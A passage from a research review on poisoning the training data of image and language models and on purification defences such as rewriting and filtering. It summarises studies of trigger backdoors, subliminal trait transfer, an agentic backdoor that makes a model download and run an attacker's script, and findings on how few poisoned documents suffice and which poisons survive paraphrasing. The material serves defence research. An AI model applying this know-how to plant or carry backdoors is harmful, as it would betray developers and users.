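The energy-based purifier is about half as effective when its own training images carry the full-size pattern. This is expected, because a pattern present in every training image counts as natural, so the chain tends to leave it in place. However, the trend isn't steady, since the purifier did better after training on the weaker poison than after training on clean images. Attack success also varied so much between classes (a standard deviation of 14.6 points around the 17.7% average) that the averages are only a rough guide.

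Poisoning the diffusion purifier had a stranger effect, making the attack less successful. The purifier may have learned all ten patterns and added traces of them to pictures of every class. The backdoor would then weaken, because each pattern would no longer be tied to one class. This could also explain why accuracy fell by almost seven points, since the classifier would have been trained on images with these traces and tested on images without them. Bhat and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, corrupting a diffusion purifier mostly harms the model's ordinary performance.

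Under the weaker attack on the classifier's data (8/255), average attack success stayed below 3% for every purifier. Accuracy with the diffusion purifier still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% as the purifier's training images became more poisoned. Bhat and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could poison both the purifier's data and the classifier's. This is reasonable for small benchmarks, but if a developer collects both datasets from the web, an attacker who spreads images widely may poison both without trying to.

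These experiments also assume a fairly passive attacker, who puts the same pattern in both places and hopes that the purifier accepts it. Every training item passes through the purifier, so an attacker who controls its weights could make it add a faint pattern to images of a chosen class, poisoning a clean dataset. Comparing purified images with their originals might not reveal this, because purification is supposed to change every image slightly.

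### Traits that pass from a rewriter to its readers

A language model used as a purifier can affect the data even if nobody has attacked it. Every passage it returns is its own output, so the purified data could pass on one of the model's traits through subliminal learning.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Asked for a favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

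The same thing happened with a more dangerous trait. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher model on insecure code, which also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They had the teacher write numbers and removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

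The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. A short calculation suggests why. Let both models start with the weights θ, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

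η·JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and Δ is η·|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, Δ has no particular meaning for the student and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Their proof covers a single small step on the teacher's full outputs, whereas a real student takes many steps on sampled text. It therefore makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

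When a developer rewrites a corpus, the rewriter therefore becomes the teacher for the whole dataset. The risk is greatest in fine-tuning, where a company might well rewrite the data with the same model it is about to train. If that model already has an unwanted trait, training on the rewritten data could reinforce it, even through passages unrelated to the trait. In pretraining, the new model starts from random weights not shared with the rewriter, so the effect that Cloud and colleagues found should not occur. The new model can still learn the style, opinions and mistakes that are visible in the rewritten text.

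Using another company's rewriter would also avoid the shared starting point, but the developer would then have to trust that company's model with every item. Changing models also may not always remove a hidden trait, since Draganov and colleagues' attack could survive paraphrasing by a different model.

### Poison that spreads through synthetic data

A backdoored model that writes training data might pass the backdoor on to later models. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary poisons mostly failed to spread this way. A poisoned model behaves badly only when a prompt concerns the poisoned subject or contains the trigger, and the prompts that developers use to generate training data seldom do either. The researchers then designed a poison hidden inside ordinary text, so that the model also reproduces it in reply to harmless prompts. This version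 spread, and attacks succeeded about as often on the later models as on the original.

The first finding is less reassuring for rewriting than for generating data from scratch, because a rewriter's prompts are passages from the corpus rather than prompts the developer chose. If the rewriter has a backdoor, an attacker can activate it by publishing pages that contain the trigger and waiting for the developer to collect them. Even a clean rewriter might follow instructions hidden in a page instead of restating it faithfully. A developer can reduce this risk by comparing each rewrite with its source and discarding those that add content, although this would not detect a subliminal trait.

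## Rewriting experiments on language-model fine-tuning data

Text purifiers have a much shorter experimental record than image purifiers. Most of the evidence on poisoned fine-tuning data comes from two 2026 studies with seemingly conflicting results. In one, a rewriting model greatly reduced the poison's effect, but in the other, the attack still worked after a different model had paraphrased every answer in the dataset.

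### Rewriting with harmless examples

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a method they call open-book benign rewriting. It handles each training item in three steps.

1. A search tool finds the three closest matches to the item in UltraFeedback, a public dataset that Halloran and Bhatt treat as benign. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.
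2. A language model receives the item, the three examples and a fixed instruction. The instruction says that an attacker has added harmful content to the text, and asks for a short, safe version without a refusal.
3. The rewritten item replaces the original in the fine-tuning set.

The rewriter received the same instruction for every item, including the clean ones. It was an 8-billion-parameter model whose publisher had edited its weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Halloran and Bhatt presumably chose it so that it would rewrite harmful items instead of declining them.

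The poisoned data came from a public benchmark, BackdoorLLM. Each set had 400 ordinary items and 400 poisoned ones, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The five attacks used the odd word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", the phrase "Current year: 2024", a random choice among several triggers, and several triggers at once. Halloran and Bhatt counted an attack as successful whenever the fine-tuned model did not refuse a request containing the trigger.

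The experiments compared rewriting guided by an instruction and examples with three other kinds of rewriting. One used the same instruction without the examples, one asked only for a paraphrase, and one, DPR, used a security instruction written for cleaning user prompts. The comparison also included CROW, which alters the training procedure, and CleanGen, which screens the trained model's output during generation.

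| Defence | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| CROW | 68.8% | 66.3% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | 59.6% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 14.7% | 49.0% |
| DPR | 53.9% | 54.4% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 42.9% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 50.3% | 47.0% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 41.0% |
| Same instruction, no examples | 45.9% | 50.8% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 40.2% |
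| Rewriting with benign examples | 31.2% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 30.7% |

The attack success rates are averaged over the five backdoors. All four kinds of rewriting beat CleanGen, the best defence applied after training, on every model except Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding the benign examples to the instruction lowered the average by nearly ten points. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the full method was only 2.4 points better than a plain paraphrase.

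It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 30.7% comes from poison, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals and the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on clean data. The measure is also crude, because a harmless or confused reply to a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker.

The success of plain paraphrasing is also puzzling. Even if a paraphrase drops "BadMagic", the harmful request and the compliant answer are still in the data, and a model trained on them could learn to comply without a trigger.

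Halloran and Bhatt did not compare rewriting with filtering, which might have done better on the more conspicuous attacks. Draganov and colleagues tried two filters on the benchmark's "BadMagic" data. One looks for unusually frequent words, and the other uses a language model to look for suspicious themes and then judge each item. Both found every poisoned item. The word filter dropped no clean items, and the language model dropped 6% of them. A developer who can remove all the poison so easily has little reason to rewrite the whole dataset.

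### What the theorem guarantees

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that benign examples make rewriting safer. It treats the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), which determine the kind of text it writes. By Bayes' theorem, adding the examples changes the odds as follows:

p(B | item, examples) / p(M | item, examples) = [p(examples | B) / p(examples | M)] × [p(B | item) / p(M | item)]

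The proof assumes the ratio in the first pair of brackets is greater than 1, because the examples come from a benign dataset. If so, the odds of the benign state must rise.

The theorem doesn't specify how much the examples raise the chance that the rewriter is in the benign state. Suppose this chance is 80% without examples, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the examples are twice as probable in the benign state, the odds become 8 to 1 and the chance rises to 89%. If they are only 1% more probable, the chance rises to 80.2%.

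A second theorem turns this into a statement about the rewritten text. Let a be the probability of benign text in the benign state and b the probability in the malicious state. The examples then raise the overall probability of benign text by

(a − b) × (the increase in the probability of the benign state)

The increase is positive only if a is greater than b, but the proof establishes that a is at least as large as b, so it shows only that the examples do no harm. This gap is small, since a rewriter whose state did not affect its output would be useless.

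The assumption about the first ratio matters more. The defender supplies benign examples regardless of what the item contains, so they carry no information about whether it is poisoned. They can help only if the rewriter uses them as a guide to what it should write. This is plausible because language models tend to imitate the examples they are given, and the experiments support it, since the examples lowered attack success on all four models.

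Both theorems also define "benign" by the text alone. A poisoned item that reads as harmless counts as benign before it is rewritten, so the proof gives no reason to expect rewriting to remove the poison.

### Harmful content without a trigger

In another test, Halloran and Bhatt used poison that had no trigger and was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. Of the 5,000 items in the fine-tuning set, 100 (2%) were harmful. They gave each model 323 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and a separate model scored the answers.

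| Model and defence | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.1% | 27.2% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 57.2% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 76.2% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 57.5% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| Same instruction, no examples | 54.1% | 49.2% | 64.4% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| DPR | 35.1% | 57.8% | 43.5% | 41.2% | 44.4% |
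| Rewriting with benign examples | 25.9% | 33.4% | 30.7% | 34.5% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing lowered the average by only seven points and did not help either Llama model. The harm was part of the text's meaning, which the paraphraser had no instruction to change.

The full method cut the average by more than half. Qwen-2.5-1.5B ended only 3.5 points above its level before fine-tuning. But Llama-3.1-8B went from complying with about 2% of harmful requests to 33%, so a developer starting with a safe model would still have lost much of that safety.

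The wording of the instruction made a surprisingly large difference. DPR included no benign examples, yet it did 15 points better than the instruction Halloran and Bhatt wrote themselves. They did not try adding examples to DPR, so a better combination may well exist.

A developer could remove the 100 harmful items instead of rewriting them. *GR-SAP* (2026) gives one reason to rewrite them. It used one model to generate examples for safety training and another to find the unsafe answers among them. Revising those answers produced a safer model than dropping them. According to the paper, these are difficult requests near the boundary of what a model should refuse, so a good answer to one of them teaches more than another easy example. Nobody had planted the unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't show how revision compares with filtering against an attacker.

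### What the rewritten data still teach

To test usefulness, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, an instruction dataset without planted poison. They fine-tuned all four models on the original and on each rewritten version, then tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
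|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIMA | 56.1 | 66.8 | 60.3 | 65.4 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 56.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Same instruction, no examples | 56.6 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Rewriting with benign examples | 56.9 | 67.1 | 60.3 | 66.9 |

The figures are simple averages of the seven published scores. Rewriting never lowered the average by more than a fraction of a point, and it often raised the average on the two larger models. On those models, the version without examples gained three to five points, considerably more than the safer version with examples.

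This is encouraging, but the benchmarks only partly measure what survives rewriting. Most of them test knowledge and common sense that a model acquires in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on rewritten data could score well on them because the data changed it less, even if it also learned less of the data's content. Developers often fine-tune to teach something specific, such as a company's procedures or how to use a programming library, and they would then need to check that the rewritten items still contain the right details.

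The rewriter will lose some details if it cannot write long enough answers. In the backdoor tests, Halloran and Bhatt limited each output to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a longer worked solution or piece of code would not fit. The rewriter may also stray from its source by borrowing content as well as tone from the three retrieved examples.

### A poison with nothing visible to remove

Draganov and colleagues published an attack in February 2026 that leaves no harmful content for a rewriter to find. They told a model to favour a chosen subject and had it write short answers to everyday instructions, then removed the answers that visibly referred to that subject. The remaining answers look ordinary, but a model fine-tuned on them tends to favour the same subject.

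The four main subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. To measure the attack's success, the team asked each fine-tuned model roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the attacker's subject. Models fine-tuned on clean data did so only 0.25% of the time on average.

Google's Gemma-3 wrote the answers in the poisoned sets, and the rewriting defence used GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer. The team compared the result with a control that dropped 10% of the items at random.

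| Attacker's subject | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, control | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Average | 57% | 39% | 60% | 33% |

The success rate fell by similar amounts for the other two models, from 56% to 39% for Gemma-3 and from 51% to 34% for OLMo-2. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. Across all four models, paraphrasing lowered the average success rate by about a third, from 56% to 36%, and the rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The average after paraphrasing was still more than 100 times as high as after clean training.

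Individual figures in the table are unreliable. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and training adds more variation, which can be large. OLMo-2's average success was 32% on the full poisoned sets but 51% on the control sets, although dropping a tenth of the items at random should have made little difference. The rise for the United Kingdom in GPT-4.1 Mini may therefore be chance. The general fall is more reliable because it appears in nearly every combination.

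Two of the items show what the paraphraser changed. One prompt asked for three often forgotten tasks for a party, and the poisoned answer was "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase listed the same three things but replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags", which removed a British expression from a dataset meant to favour the United Kingdom. In a message of sympathy about a dead pet, "Oh, love, how dreadful" became "Oh, dear, that's awful". A paraphraser can replace the words, but it has to keep the choice of what to mention and much of the tone.

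Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations in pretraining, which link subtle patterns of wording and framing to particular subjects. This would explain how the attack can pass a preference between unrelated models, which ordinary subliminal learning had failed to do. Consistent with this, the attack worked better on open-ended instructions, where the model writing the answers had more choices to make.

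### Filters that knew the attack

Filtering was less effective than paraphrasing against this poison. Draganov and colleagues gave one filter a clean version of the dataset so that it could look for words the poison had made more common. They gave another filter, a language model, a full description of the attack and its subject. Both filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned items for each of the four subjects.

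Less informed versions of the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so even the informed versions flagged hardly more than a filter would by mistake. This is partly because the team had already removed the visible references that such filters look for, but the obstacle is realistic, since an attacker can run a filter too. After the better-informed language model had filtered the data, fine-tuning on the rest still gave an average success rate of 48% across the four models, compared with 36% after paraphrasing.

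One filter did about as well as paraphrasing, but it relied on training data that no ordinary defender would have. The team trained a small model on thousands of known poisoned items for each of the four subjects and dropped everything the model didn't classify as clean. Attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini then succeeded 32% of the time on average. The filter stopped the Stalin attack completely but did little against the Reagan attack, which succeeded 56% of the time. The traces of poisoning are evidently easier to detect for some subjects than for others.

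### How much of the data the attacker controls

Every item in the main poisoned sets came from the attacker. Draganov and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean items in sets of 5,000 and 10,000. The share of poisoned items mattered more than their number, unlike with some backdoors. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

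A defender could therefore also dilute a suspect dataset with clean data. As the team points out, this requires a lot of data that the defender already trusts. A defender who has that much may not need the suspect dataset.

It also narrows the range of likely attackers. Someone who slips a few items into a large fine-tuning set is unlikely to succeed with this method, whereas a supplier who provides the whole set is in a good position to use it. Overtly harmful items are far more effective in small amounts. In Halloran and Bhatt's test without triggers, making up 2% of the data with such items raised compliance with harmful requests from 13% to 69%. But they are also much easier for a filter or a rewriter to recognise.

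### Why the two studies disagree

The results look less contradictory when the comparison covers only plain paraphrasing, which both teams tested.

| Poison | Without rewriting | After plain paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance with a trigger | 75% | 41% |
| Harmful compliance without a trigger | 69% | 62% |
| Hidden preference | 56% | 36% |

Paraphrasing reduced the hidden preference by a larger proportion than it reduced overt harm without a trigger, so the visibility of the poison alone doesn't determine whether rewriting works. A faithful paraphrase does poorly whenever the poison is part of the meaning, however visible it is.

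Halloran and Bhatt got their best results by instructing their rewriter to change the meaning of harmful text, rather than preserve it, and giving it examples of what to write instead. This works only if the rewriter can recognise the harm. If an answer lists three things to remember for a party, the rewriter has nothing to correct, even if it has been told of the attack.

The teams also measured different things. A refusal test cannot detect a preference for a country or a politician, so a model could pass every test in Halloran and Bhatt's study and still have the hidden trait. Draganov and colleagues asked about favourites, and those questions would not detect a model that had lost its refusals. Their full datasets were also larger, with about 52,000 items compared with 800 in the backdoor tests.

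Differences between the fine-tuned models probably explain little. With no defence in place, Draganov and colleagues' attack also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models that Halloran and Bhatt used. Its success rate was 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism.

Open-book benign rewriting still needs to be tested against the hidden preference. The retrieved examples come from another source, and a rewriter that imitates them might replace more of the original framing than a faithful paraphrase does. The theorem neither predicts this nor rules it out. The test would also have to measure how much useful content is lost with the framing, since the two may be hard to separate in a short answer.

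### When the paraphraser has the trait

In other experiments, the rewriter was the source of the unwanted trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* told a model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase text on other subjects. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases made another model up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal. The preference was passed on even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

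*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the result with Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for tigers. The model was told to love tigers and to paraphrase Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that Draganov and colleagues also used, while preserving its meaning. The researchers filtered the output more strictly than in their other tests, because ordinary language could more easily hint at tigers. The preference still transferred, and they traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

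Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter, which rarely refuses anything, wrote all the fine-tuning data for models whose safety was judged by how often they refused requests. Halloran and Bhatt didn't test whether any of the rewriter's tendency not to refuse passed on to those models.

### Changing the training instead of the text

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares paraphrasing with a defence that leaves the data unchanged. Models told to love an animal wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems, and the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the same models on the correct solutions. Paraphrasing often failed to stop the preference from passing to the copies.

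That failure is weak evidence against rewriting as a defence, because the team reworded only the instructions for formatting the answer and left the reasoning, which the biased model had written, unchanged.

Their own method, liminal training, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_CE + λ(t) · L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model predicts the training text well. L_KL is a penalty that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. In the main experiments, its weight λ was 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then fell steadily to zero. This schedule keeps the model close to the original at first and lets it learn more freely later.

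Ordinary fine-tuning on the biased reasoning raised the probability of naming the animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points across five models and eight animals, compared with 0.9 points under liminal training. Average accuracy on the maths problems rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 points with liminal training. Some individual effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the wolf from 3% to 57%, and under liminal training it still rose to 23%. Liminal training also reduced Llama-3-8B's improvement in maths by about seven points.

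The penalty worked less well when the team applied it only in the last pass, apparently because the model had already acquired the trait. A strong penalty throughout training suppressed the trait but also limited the model's improvement at maths.

They also tried the method on a visible trait. A different model solved the maths problems in French, and a small Qwen model learned from its solutions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen model gave most of its answers in French, even to questions in English. Liminal training kept French at its original level, but maths accuracy was 52%, compared with 59%. A rewriter could have removed this trait by translating the solutions, probably without the loss in accuracy.

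Liminal training's main advantage over rewriting is that nobody has to guess where in the text a trait is hidden. But it requires control over the training run and assumes the original model doesn't have the trait. The team couldn't reliably pass on harmful behaviour through unrelated data with these models, so they have no evidence that the method protects against such transfer.

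## Evidence from the pretraining of large models

Bhat and colleagues based their case for purification largely on web-scale data of the kind used in pretraining. A direct test would plant poison in a pretraining corpus, purify the corpus with a generative model, train on the result and check for the backdoor. A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no such test. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote only fine-tuning data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a small experiment that rewrote poisoned web pages but didn't train a model on them. Other researchers have poisoned pretraining runs without purifying the data, and their results show roughly how good a purifier would have to be.

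### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure pretraining poison as a share of the corpus. This made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents matters much more than the share. (This is the study behind the "sudo" example given earlier.)

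They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. Repeat runs and some variation in the amount of clean text brought the total to 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

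The team measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

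A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gave a similar result. The team tested it by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in the attack's success when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 items to 100,000.

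The rule isn't universal, since the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted in fine-tuning data depended on the poisoned share. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger, whereas any clean answer may weaken a general preference.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and that they tried only a few simple behaviours. More complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

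### What the count asks of a purifier

Suppose an attacker plants N documents and 250 intact ones are enough. The purifier must then neutralise more than

1 − 250/N

of them. For 10,000 planted documents, this is 97.5%.

| Documents planted | Removal rate that leaves 250 | Removal rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

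The last column is the safer target because Souly and colleagues saw the attack fail with 100 poisoned documents and succeed with 250, and the threshold could lie anywhere in between.

The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so a developer can't increase the share of poisoned documents that the purifier can safely miss by adding more clean data. That share halves if an attacker doubles the number of poisoned documents.

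The formula treats every document as either intact or harmless, which suits a filter better than a purifier. A purifier might leave a weak trace of the poison in all 10,000 documents, and nobody has measured how many weak traces have the same effect as one intact document. Weak traces can add up, as they apparently did when Narcissus covered a whole class of images.

A purifier's misses are also unlikely to be independent. If an attacker finds one wording that the purifier preserves, they can use it in every document. A purifier that removes 99% of the poison in a mixed test set could then remove almost none of it in a real attack.

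### Whether the backdoor reaches the finished model

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already looked at the later training stages in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models clean instruction and safety training. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (and so leak private instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour one product over another or to believe a false fact.

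Every attack except harmful compliance had a measurable effect on the finished models. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. It still clearly worked when the poison was 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, so the two studies' results are roughly consistent on how little text this backdoor needs.

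Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it.

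One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in normal work at the targeted company. The team also wrote two kinds of poisoned documents: some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix.

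| Trigger | Poison states the rule in prose | Poison imitates conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These results are for the finished 4-billion-parameter agent with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The best attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

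A poison rate of 0.1% means about 500,000 documents here. With only 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. With about 50,000, it worked on 0.8%. The test had about 1,000 prompts, so the difference is about six prompts and is probably noise. The 2,500 documents barely installed this backdoor, even though 250 reliably produced gibberish, so a developer can't use 250 as a general threshold. Hu and colleagues didn't try the file-path trigger at lower rates, so nobody knows how many documents that more effective version needs.

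Their results give another reason to doubt rewriting as a defence. Rewriting might well remove the odd punctuation used in the weaker attack, but the most effective poison plainly stated a rule about an ordinary file path, which a faithful rewrite would probably keep.

Poison without a trigger may fade more easily. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest poison rate, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, a difference too small to be informative with only 20 test questions per pair of companies. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

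Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, and Zhang and colleagues had seen planted preferences last through later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The studies used different poisons and post-training data, so they don't settle how model size affects persistence. Still, instruction tuning offers many chances to correct a general bias but few to correct a response to a trigger that is absent from the tuning data.

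### What rewriting removes from web pages

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting against the four attacks from Zhang and colleagues' study. They inserted the poison as comments on web pages that had passed a standard set of quality filters. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. Developers rewrite web text in a similar way to improve its quality.

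| Poison | Pages tested | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 310 | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Favouring one company | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

As expected from the argument about meaning, the paraphraser cleaned up strings that looked like errors and mostly kept the claims. It also kept the content of the unsafe answers in 70.0% of cases, even though it usually dropped the trigger beside them. Training on these pages might not teach a model the backdoor, but it would still expose the model to the unsafe answers without the trigger.

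If 1.2% of gibberish documents survive rewriting, an attacker who needs 250 intact ones must get about 21,000 into the corpus, 83 times as many as without rewriting. This figure is very uncertain because only 3 of the 257 pages kept the poison. The true survival rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3.4%, so the attacker could need between about 7,000 and 100,000 documents. For a claim that survives 65.3% of the time, the attacker needs only about one and a half times as many documents as without rewriting.

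An 83-fold increase would be a serious obstacle for an attacker. Graf and colleagues estimate that a poisoned comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training corpus, so placing 250 comments takes about 190,000 attempts. With rewriting, the attacker would need about 16 million attempts.

However, the estimate combines two experiments that used different poisons. Graf and colleagues used random Unicode characters in a question-and-answer format, whereas Souly and colleagues used random tokens after a passage of ordinary text. A model may also learn something about the trigger from a page that no longer contains visible gibberish, and only a training run would show whether it does.

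Existing quality filters offer much less protection. Of the comments that reached the extracted text, 5.5% of the poisoned ones and 7.2% of the natural ones passed the filters. The filters evaluate whole pages, and one short comment hardly changes the page. Graf and colleagues also tried a simple adaptive attack, in which GPT-4.1 revised comments over several rounds using feedback on which had passed. Survival didn't rise significantly, probably for the same reason.

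They suggest stripping comments from pages before training, or filtering them separately. Against poison in comments, this would take far less computation than rewriting every page, and it would work on false claims as well as gibberish. It would not remove poison from the main text of a page the attacker controls.

### Why removing a topic is easier

The best evidence that cleaning a pretraining corpus can change a model comes from filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release models that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. They tested for that knowledge with harmless questions about related biology.

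The filter first looked for words from a list compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. The strictest version dropped every document with two or more listed words, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the final stage of training and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

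The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on the harder form of the biology test and showed no noticeable loss on general benchmarks. When the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they resisted learning it much better than models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could use the dangerous information if a prompt supplied it.

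A planted trigger is harder to filter out, mainly because the defender doesn't know what to look for. Virology has a recognisable vocabulary, so O'Brien and colleagues could compile a list of terms and deliberately remove more than necessary. An attacker can put a trigger in documents on any subject. If the poisoned documents were about cooking, their filter would leave nearly all of them in the corpus.

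Missed documents also matter more when filtering out poison than when filtering out knowledge. The fine-tuning results suggest that a few overlooked virology papers teach a model little, whereas 250 overlooked documents can install a complete gibberish backdoor. The 300 million tokens that failed to restore the missing knowledge are about 700 times as much text as those 250 documents contain. The two experiments differ too much for the ratio to be exact, but they show that a simple reaction is much easier to teach than a body of knowledge.

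O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Other teams had filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in few documents, and less well for propensities such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can show without special knowledge.

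A backdoor shares features of both. Writing gibberish takes no knowledge, so no filter can remove the ability, but the model learns to link it to the trigger only from the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the attacker's command, even when the input contained the trigger. A developer who could find and remove every poisoned document would therefore prevent the backdoor.

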